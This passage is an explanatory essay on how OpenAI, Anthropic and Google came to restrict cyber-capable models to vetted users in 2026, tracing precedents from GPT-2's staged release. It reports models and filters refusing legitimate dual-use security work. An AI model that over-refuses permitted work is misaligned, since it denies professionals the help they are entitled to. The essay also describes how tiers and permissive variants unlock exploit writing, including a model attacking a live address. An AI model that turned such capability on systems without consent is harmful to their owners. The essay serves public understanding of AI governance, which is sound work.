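# Why rival AI labs converge on the same access restrictions after criticizing them

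## What is an access restriction, and what needs explaining?

On April 21, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the rival AI company Anthropic for limiting its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organizations it had chosen. He was speaking in the podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (Core Memory, 2026). Nine days later, he announced that OpenAI's new cybersecurity model would go only to a select group of approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). On September 2, Google's vice president for security and privacy, Flynn, announced a "limited access program" for governments and trusted partners in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

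An access restriction is a limit that a developer sets on who may use a model, or on what the model will do for whom. All three companies now have them, but one announced its restriction soon after ridiculing a rival's, and that needs explaining. The first step is to check how similar the practices are, because "restricted access" covers several mechanisms, and a company can sincerely object to one while using another.

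### How a developer controls access

A trained language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and control over access depends first on where that file is stored. Companies keep a hosted model's weights on their own computers or a cloud partner's, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can decline some requests, close an account or switch the model off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can't do any of these things afterwards, because the copies run on other people's machines.

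Restrictions of the kind Altman mocked therefore work only for hosted models, and probably only for a while. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February post that launched its own scheme, predicts that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, will soon be broadly available from different providers.

Developers combine several controls on a hosted model. They train the model to refuse certain requests; OpenAI gives stealing credentials as a clear case. Because trained models still comply with some of these requests, developers also run classifiers, automated filters that scan traffic for signs of misuse. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it offers to the public, sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which IT Brief New Zealand lists as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Depending on the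 group, the system blocks the request, monitors it or lets it through. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's system passed suspicious requests to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them outright, as Masnick (2026) describes on the news site Techdirt. Filters also flag some legitimate requests, and OpenAI warned in February that people doing ordinary security work might run into its filters while it calibrated them.

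Refusal training and classifiers can't establish who is using a model, so developers need identity checks for that. A trusted access program builds on these checks to give vetted people or organizations capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Some programs vet more heavily than others. Anyone with an ordinary paid subscription can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, while Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is more restrictive. According to the program's page, Google runs background checks on an applicant's security history and ethical record, and allows only an organization's internal security teams to use the model. It also requires phishing-resistant logins and forbids partners to share or resell their access. These last conditions make sense because a vetted account is worth stealing.

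### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the May 7 post that accompanied the restricted model's release, gives a worked example of how these layers combine. Following it requires a few security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw, for example to crash a machine or take it over. A flaw that the makers do not yet know about is a zero-day. Once the flaw is public and a patch exists, it is called an N-day, and it remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

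In the example, a user asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for an N-day, which is a flaw that has already been publicly disclosed. The makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed this one in December 2025. It lets an outsider run commands on a vulnerable server.

On the default tier, the public version of GPT-5.5, either the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and points the user to the Trusted Access for Cyber program, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version of React a server runs. On the trusted tier, the same model builds a deliberately vulnerable practice server, writes the exploit, runs both and adds a file of instructions.

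The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live internet address and execute "uname" there, a harmless command that prints the name and version of the operating system. A reply would prove that a stranger can run commands on the machine. The trusted-tier model declines and proposes ways to check the user's own systems without an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the permissive variant (a version trained or configured to refuse fewer sensitive requests), probes the target, breaks into what OpenAI describes as a test service and returns the system's details.

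OpenAI uses two different controls across these tiers. Between the default and the trusted tier, it changes the filtering, so vetted users meet fewer blocks on the same model. Between the trusted tier and GPT-5.5-Cyber, it changes the model's training. In May, at least, this hardly changed the model's skill. OpenAI wrote that the first preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it did not mean the variant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders got permission to use an ability that the public model already had behind its safeguards. Anthropic had taken a blunter approach in April. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the Mythos restriction, said that the company had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, with or without safeguards.

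Some requests are supposed to stay blocked even for approved users, including requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit third parties' systems. The third-party rule is hard to enforce from the conversation alone, because an internet address does not show whether its owner has consented to a test. For this reason, OpenAI pairs the permissive variant with stronger verification, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses. The example is OpenAI's own illustration on a product page, so it is good evidence of what the company intends to allow and block, but rather weak evidence of how reliably it enforces those limits.

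### Why the same ability serves both sides

An ability is dual use when it serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. Anthropic describes every security capability as dual use in explaining its classifiers. A defender wants a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious and to test whether a repair worked. An attacker wants the same exploit to break in. OpenAI's February post gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer or from a thief who has stolen the code. They differ in who owns the code and what they do next, which the text of the request doesn't show.

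Developers cannot easily remove a model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities while keeping its ability to patch them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical companion to Anthropic's April announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

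A model can become good at finding software flaws before it becomes good at exploiting them. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but close to useless at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. That jump mattered more to Anthropic than the bug-finding did. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the primary motivations for the limited release.

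Even when a flaw is public, withholding an exploit for it can give users more time to install the patch. As *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. This used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry worm, for example, spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant patch. In the paper's tests, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox security patches into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release containing that fix. The model also built eight complete exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows, at about $2,000 each, without access to the source code.

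Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and the Firefox trials targeted only the browser's JavaScript engine. Xiao and colleagues also note that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the step they measured used to be slow, and the case for treating a published flaw as safe to discuss depended on that.

Because the companies cannot separate the ability to defend from the ability to attack, all three have chosen to give defenders access first. Carlini and colleagues cite the fuzzer as a precedent. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software random inputs until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers, and they did, but they have since become a staple of defense. The Anthropic researchers expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", after a difficult period in which attackers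 could be ahead. Early access is meant to help during that period by letting chosen defenders find and repair flaws in the most widely used systems before equally capable models reach everybody else. Flynn calls this an "adaptation window".

Whether the window is long enough depends on how fast people can fix the flaws. When Anthropic announced the restriction, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because human experts were checking the most severe reports before sending them on. The work on N-days also implies that attackers can learn from each patch where a flaw used to be. Owners who update quickly benefit from the head start, but a hospital with medical devices that it can rarely take offline may be more exposed for a time. The restriction also left out some defenders, and by June organizations had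 spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Many developers base some of these decisions on a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. The central part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule it out, the company must add those safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also gives the example of several companies that released models that year with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would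 help novices make biological weapons. Most framework commitments remain voluntary. Frameworks may help explain the convergence because two companies with similar thresholds and test results could arrive at similar restrictions independently.

### Similarity, copying and agreement

Suppose two bakeries on one street raise their prices in the same week. Flour may have become more expensive, one baker may have seen the other's new prices, or the two may have talked. A customer can't tell from the prices which explanation is true. People arguing about AI companies often shift from the first explanation to the second or third, so we need to use terms carefully.

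One can observe similar conduct directly by comparing the schemes. Convergence means that competitors' practices become more alike over time, whatever the cause, and it is a matter of degree. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described two different approaches, with Anthropic admitting about 40 organizations and OpenAI taking applications for a less guarded version of a model that the public could already use. Each company has since moved closer to the other's approach. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's restricted model had become more capable as well as more permissive. In October, Anthropic reorganized its verification program into three tiers, which look much like the arrangement OpenAI had described in May.

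Copying means that the second company acted as it did because the first had. To test whether OpenAI copied Anthropic, we would ask whether it would still have limited GPT-5.5-Cyber if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone. Coming second is only weak evidence of copying, and it is not clear which company came second. OpenAI had begun piloting its trusted access program in February, two months before the Mythos announcement, with an invitation-only route for researchers who wanted more permissive models. A company can also copy part of another's approach, such as the idea of a head start, while keeping its own rules on who gets access.

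Agreement requires still more. The companies must have communicated, and each must have committed to a course on the understanding that the others would do the same. This need not be secret or sinister, since industries often write common standards openly. Anthropic and Google were certainly in contact. In its April announcement, Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set industry standards and named Google as a launch partner for Mythos Preview, five months before Google opened its own program. But nothing in the announcement commits Google to restrict its own models, so this contact does not amount to an agreement.

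Four explanations for the convergence are worth considering, and more than one may be true. Each lab may have tested its own models, found much the same dangerous abilities, and concluded that it should restrict access. The labs may have imitated one another, taking a rival's choice as a guide to what a responsible developer does when nobody is sure. They may have wanted to protect their reputations and increase their profits, since a restriction can shield a company from blame for an accident and make its product more desirable to the customers it admits. Or governments may have pressed for limits, publicly or privately, and the labs went along.

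## Did rival labs copy what they had criticized in 2026?

OpenAI already had a model available only to vetted users when Altman mocked Anthropic on April 21. It had released that model a week earlier, under a program that began in February. Altman was therefore criticizing something rather close to his own company's practice at the time, and the familiar account that he ridiculed a restriction and then adopted it nine days later has the order wrong. His criticism may have been inconsistent with OpenAI's practice, but it doesn't show a sudden change of mind.

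### Who moved first

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then considered its most capable model for cybersecurity. The company put filters on the model for all users but let people who proved their identity work with fewer interruptions. OpenAI wrote that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work", and it wanted to reduce that friction. It also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

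*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) explains that users pass the identity check by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the firm Persona processes. Willison, a programmer writing in April, admitted that he had missed the February launch, so OpenAI's earlier start was easy to overlook even for people who follow these products.

Anthropic went much further on April 7. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants, and nobody else could use the model, even with filters. The company promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Tokens are the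 fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Anthropic did not present this arrangement as permanent. In the same announcement, it said its eventual goal was to let customers "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and it planned to test new filters on a weaker model first. In a footnote, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose legitimate work the filters interrupted. OpenAI had already been running roughly the same kind of program for two months.

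On April 9, Axios' *Scoop* reported, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. Axios first reported that OpenAI would stagger the release of its new general-purpose model, as Anthropic had done, but later corrected the story because the product was separate from that model. Axios' April 7 story on the launch, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, includes a similar line about OpenAI, but Axios added it in a later, undated update. April 9 is the safer date for the first public report of OpenAI's plan.

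OpenAI had almost certainly started work before Anthropic's announcement, since companies don't develop such a product in two days. But OpenAI could still have chosen its launch date or first customers with Mythos in mind. Journalists had reported on Mythos's abilities before April 7, and Anthropic had been trying out the model with an even smaller group, so people at OpenAI could have known about it.

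On April 14 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive variant of GPT-5.4, and divided its access program into tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams but reserve the new variant for the highest tier. OpenAI initially offered the variant only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and not yet to US government agencies. It released the variant partly because some partners had complained that earlier GPT models sometimes refused dual-use questions.

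OpenAI had the first program in which an identity check unlocks a less restricted model, and Anthropic was the first of the three companies in 2026 to withhold an entire new model from the public because of its hacking skill.

### What Altman objected to

Altman criticized Anthropic's handling of Mythos on Core Memory, where he and his co-founder Greg Brockman were looking back over ten years of OpenAI. He thought Anthropic was using alarm about the model to sell it, and he objected to limiting such a powerful tool to a small group of users. But he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

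These complaints need different evidence. The one about marketing depends on how Anthropic described the danger and what it was selling. In April the company warned that the fallout from such models "could be severe" and listed its prices further down the same page, so the suspicion has some basis. But that doesn't show the warning was false, because a company can have a commercial reason to talk about a real danger.

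By then, OpenAI publicly objected to limiting access to a small circle of users. On April 14, Fouad Matin, one of its cybersecurity researchers, had told reporters, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." He was objecting to a developer selecting a small number of users itself. That objection is compatible with checking people's identities before giving them a risky tool.

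Altman did not object to restriction itself in April. To do so, he would have had to argue that a developer should withhold nothing of this kind from anyone. That position would have been hard to reconcile with his concession about safety, and OpenAI's own program would have been an obvious counterexample.

Later in the year he came a little closer to it, but he still objected to how much liberty would be given up. SiliconANGLE quoted him on people so nervous about AI that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and interpreted the remark as a veiled reference to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

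Altman's April 30 post announcing GPT-5.5-Cyber has a similar emphasis. LatestLY's *GPT-5.5-Cyber Announced* (2026) reproduces the text, in which he promised that OpenAI would settle the terms of access with the government and "the entire ecosystem". That phrase sounds like a criticism of Glasswing's selective list of partners. But in the previous sentence, Altman said the model would go to "critical cyber defenders", a description Anthropic could have used for its own partners.

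### How the designs changed from May to October

On May 7, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. The public had been using GPT-5.5 for about two weeks. OpenAI had designed the restricted variant to refuse fewer requests, without making it much more capable.

This restriction was much milder than Anthropic's. A security engineer whom OpenAI turned down could still use GPT-5.5 within its filters and apply for the intermediate tier, while an engineer outside Glasswing could get only a Claude model that was far weaker at this work. Axios reported that outside testing had put GPT-5.5 close behind Mythos Preview at hacking, so OpenAI was selling the public, with filters, nearly the same ability that Anthropic was withholding.

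Anthropic began by adding about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026). They came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. This comes close to conceding Altman's point, at least on the number of users.

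In the same post, Anthropic said it could not yet sell Mythos-level skill to everyone because a general release would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later, on June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the first cautiously described work that was nearly finished. Anthropic had reversed its April position on public access to this level of ability within nine weeks, a sharper turn than anything OpenAI did that spring.

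Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to its Glasswing partners without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic reported that the public version passes a request to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions and otherwise performs about as well as Mythos 5. The US government forced the company to temporarily suspend both models that month, but the design remained in place.

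Anthropic's approach closely resembles what OpenAI had been doing, as Axios noted that week. At both companies, the public gets a strong model behind filters, and vetted users get fewer restrictions. The main technical difference is that OpenAI trained a separate variant to refuse less, while Anthropic removed some of the filters.

In August Anthropic began letting more people benefit from the restricted model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, can do much less harm. The company therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product, and began working with security firms to build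 the model into their tools. Customers see a list of flaws and fixes but can't ask the model for an exploit.

On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given users fewer blocks on its less powerful models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three tiers for qualifying security teams, each of which includes Mythos 5.1. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one of these tiers, Specialized Access, so the invitation list that Altman had mocked became one level of a program that takes applications. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes the program as similar to OpenAI's. He is a single user, but he had already enrolled in OpenAI's program and has also gone through Anthropic's application.

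OpenAI moved in the other direction. By June its approved users were getting some extra skill along with the extra permission.

Google's September program included the largest group of organizations. In a September 2 post, Flynn put the number of partners at more than 650, which is about 13 times as many as Glasswing had at its start. They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, and CodeMender, a software agent that finds flaws, writes repairs and checks them. Flynn wrote that Google would first serve governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology many others depend on. Organizations apply through Google's cloud sales staff. According to Google DeepMind, partners may simulate attacks with authorization, take software apart to see how it works, and analyze malware, all for defense or academic research.

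On September 30 Google restricted access to its most powerful general model, Gemini 4 Argon. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that Google gave a version without cybersecurity guardrails to vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program and to its internal teams. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait while Google adjusted the safeguards for the public version.

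Developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers waited 13 days, until Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for them on October 13 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The page's title promises the model to "everyone", but in the Gemini app only subscribers to the paid Pro and Ultra plans got it, as Oberoi (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*. Google also said it was extending Fairwind to hundreds of additional partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the post. Google was practicing staged release, which means opening a model to successively larger groups, on a very short timetable.

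### The schemes side by side

Anthropic has two rows in the table because its April and October arrangements differ so much.

| Scheme | What the company withholds | Who qualifies | Who decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, April | Mythos Preview, entirely | Launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software | Anthropic, by selection | Weaker Claude models |
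| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber, May | Looser filtering on GPT-5.5, and the permissive variant GPT-5.5-Cyber | Verified defenders for the looser filtering; defenders of critical infrastructure for the variant | OpenAI, after an application and identity checks | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |
| Google: Fairwind Program, September and October | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and Argon without cybersecurity guardrails | Governments, critical infrastructure operators, major technology platforms and security partners | Google, after background checks | Argon with guardrails, from October 13; CodeMender with public models for cloud customers |
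| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program, October | Mythos 5.1, and looser filtering on other models | Security teams that apply, at three levels | Anthropic, after vetting | Fable 5.1 and other models, with filters that block most cybersecurity work |

The last column changed most. In April the public could not use Anthropic's strongest model. By October all three companies were selling a filtered version of a leading model and giving approved defenders a less filtered one. The column on who decides has hardly changed. The developer chooses in every row, though Anthropic has consulted the US government about expanding access to Mythos.

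### Was OpenAI hypocritical?

Whether Altman was hypocritical depends on exactly what he condemned. He did not condemn every access restriction, which would plainly have been hypocritical because OpenAI was restricting access at the time.

The charge is weak when applied to Altman's complaint about marketing, because a company can vet its users and still believe that a rival exaggerates. But Altman released OpenAI's cybersecurity model only to approved defenders, so he can't easily dismiss Anthropic's caution as pure salesmanship. His concession on the podcast suggests that he knew this.

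The charge of copying is strongest where OpenAI limited access to a small group of users. On the day Matin told reporters that nobody should pick winners and losers, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a first group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers it had chosen. About three weeks later, it chose what looks like an even narrower group to receive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI's defense was that access would broaden as its checks improved. Anthropic had also said in April that it wanted to reach many more users once its safeguards were ready, so if that promise excuses OpenAI, it excuses Anthropic too. OpenAI can fairly say that the people it left out lost much less than those Anthropic left out, because they kept a filtered version of nearly the same model and many of them could apply for the middle tier.

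The dates are evidence against the charge that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Given the February program and the April 9 report, OpenAI would very probably have had a cybersecurity model for vetted users that spring even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

It is less certain whether OpenAI copied its choice of first users. In February it invited security researchers and teams to express interest in its more permissive models, and in April it talked of thousands of individuals. In May, a month after Glasswing began, it reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. If OpenAI borrowed anything from Anthropic, it may have been the choice of whom to serve first. But the change could also have other causes. GPT-5.5 was a stronger model than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI wrote that conversations with security leaders in government and business had informed its approach.

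One could also accuse Anthropic of copying OpenAI, which had identity checks, tiers and a filtered public model in place before Anthropic offered Mythos-level skill in the same way. But Anthropic had announced the verification program and the goal of a wider release on April 7, a week before OpenAI introduced its new tiers, and it did not mention OpenAI's program in its June or August posts. The order of events is consistent with Anthropic having copied OpenAI's February pilot or having run into the same practical problem a few months later.

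### Had Google criticized anyone?

Google did not copy a restriction it had criticized. In his September post, Flynn announced a program whose purpose was to limit access. The post included what look like swipes at competitors, but they compared products on cost and usefulness. He wrote of "enormous frontier models" that could be expensive to deploy and difficult to control, and said that "Spotting weaknesses creates awareness and fear", whereas fixing them delivers security. He named no rival, though a reader in September would probably have thought of Mythos.

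Of the three companies, Google is the most likely to have learned from a rival's example. It was a launch partner in Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and one of the cloud companies through which participants could reach the model. This gave it months to watch a restricted release from the inside before running its own. When Flynn explained why defenders should go first, he gave essentially the same reason as Anthropic.

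When Google held back Argon, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* that the rollout mirrored Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. The article quoted Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who wrote that releasing abilities like Argon's safely "requires a phased approach".

That comparison was already out of date, because Anthropic had been selling a filtered Mythos-class model to the public since the summer. Google planned from the start to release Argon to the public and did so in less than two weeks. The Argon release therefore looks more like Anthropic's practice in June, or OpenAI's in May, with a short delay before the public version. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for early access to new models, so a rival's example was not the only influence on its timing.

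### The same arrangement in biology

OpenAI also restricts access outside hacking, to a biology model called GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic had for some time blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it also began redirecting most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced attackers might seek help with very dangerous research and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

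In one test, Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than software built specifically for work on proteins, though the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. That skill would be useful to gene-therapy researchers, but it might also be useful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

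Such a broad block hinders a lot of legitimate research, so Anthropic announced a trusted access program for biology at the same time, initially for a small number of researchers. They would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on, since being trusted with biology does not entitle a researcher to help with hacking. Liu writes that by the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the one for cybersecurity.

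The argument for giving defenders a head start is weaker in biology. A software company can repair a flaw in the weeks when only defenders have the model, but nobody can protect a population against an unknown virus that quickly. Anthropic said its biology program was meant to speed up research and the discovery of treatments. The two fields do share the problem that OpenAI described in February. Filters broad enough to stop attackers also stop professionals, who then need an exemption, and the developer has to check who is asking for it. Any company that sells a strong model to the public behind such filters will have this problem, even without a rival to imitate.

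## Had AI developers reversed themselves this way before?

AI developers have reversed their positions on access several times since 2019, OpenAI more often than most. Altman's complaint that Anthropic used alarm about Mythos to sell it closely resembles criticism of OpenAI in February 2019, when the company declined to release a text generator called GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the announcement's seven authors, later co-founded Anthropic.

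### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is very small by 2026 standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. It could continue a prompt for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam, so it published a version about 8% of the full size and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

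OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew some researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many organizations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

Many researchers were unimpressed, and the technology news site The Next Web collected some of their reactions. Matt Gardner complained that journalists had received early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily create fake news without AI. The digital-rights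 group EFF left open whether withholding the model was right, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

These critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating a danger and of giving the wrong people access first. In April 2026, OpenAI staff made much the same two complaints about Anthropic.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It calls this a staged release, a term it introduced in May in what MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. The February announcement contained no schedule, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's November report on the episode, is written as if the company had chosen a staged release from the start.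 The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to be careful with any company's later account of why it restricted something.

While OpenAI withheld the full model from the public, it shared its larger models with research groups at Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. This was in effect a small trusted access program. Negotiating each agreement took a lot of work, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then letting them use several models on the same terms. OpenAI's 2026 program works roughly that way.

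The Cornell partners asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little risk. But the Middlebury partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI had nonetheless seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

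That finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had mostly watched public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that a government or a sophisticated criminal group would be much harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse suggests that the more alarming predictions about ordinary internet users were wrong, but it provides little evidence about anyone else.

The critics were right that outsiders could copy the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University published a version of the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that this took about $50,000 of cloud computing, and wrote that the two students had no previous experience in language modeling. If they could do it, many others could too. *OpenGPT-2* also argued that large language models were the best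 available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them. The students also rebuilt the training data, which people were still downloading close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI's restriction on the full model lasted about six months. By the time the company released it, other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case.

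### Who followed OpenAI, and who changed their minds

Imitation among AI developers is easier to document in 2019 than in 2026. Hugging Face, a company that builds language tools, held back the large version of a chatbot model based on GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles for research on detecting them. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as "equivalent in size" to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

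AI21 set its limit by what others had already released, which is nearly direct evidence of copying. But most of these examples come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting its experiment as influential. The Grover researchers had also analyzed the threats themselves, so they weren't simply following a rival.

The clearest change of mind came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had made his own copy of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he promised to release the full-size model on July 1, 2019, unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. Discussions with researchers persuaded him to keep it private. He had no funding and no product to protect, so neither profit nor government pressure is a plausible explanation for his reversal.

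LeCun's employer later restricted a model too. In June 2023 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta told The Independent that it would not release the model or its code "because of the potential risks of misuse". Microsoft had withheld a similar model, VALL-E, for the same reason (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

With Voicebox, Meta accepted the principle LeCun had ridiculed, that a developer may withhold a model because people could use it to deceive others. It would be unfair to call LeCun a hypocrite for this, since he had marked his 2019 tweet as a joke and nothing suggests that he personally decided what to do with Voicebox. Fraud with a copied voice is also a more specific danger than bad text on the internet. In the week of the Voicebox announcement, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023)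 reported that LeCun thought an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous", but that is a separate question from fraud. Salesforce acted more consistently with its chief scientist's skepticism by publishing its own large text generator, CTRL, along with an analysis of the social risks.

### Hosted access becomes normal

Unlike GPT-2, OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was available only through an API when it launched in June 2020. The API let customers' software send requests to the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organizations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off a customer who misused it. At first, OpenAI gave access only to approved customers, and it reviewed each application they built before it went live.

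Hosting let OpenAI sell a model without losing control of it. It also made the company's motives harder to tell apart, because a developer would keep the weights private whether it wanted revenue or feared misuse. Anthropic and Google later sold access to their strongest models the same way. By 2026 the leading labs were arguing about which customers should get access, and rarely about whether to publish the weights of their best models.

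Other developers struggled to host a model first and release it openly later. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI described something much like Project Glasswing two years before Anthropic launched it. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) sent comments on open-weight models to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. OpenAI suggested giving critical infrastructure providers early access to AI models so that they could improve their defenses. It also wrote that if a model were rigorously shown to pose severe risks, the developer might limit API deployment to give others time to prepare. It compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret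 until there is a patch.

OpenAI had publicly supported giving defenders a head start long before Altman mocked Anthropic's version of the idea. When it chose critical infrastructure defenders as the first users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, it was also following its own suggestion. Anthropic's example may have affected the timing, but OpenAI already had the idea.

### Meta closes a model

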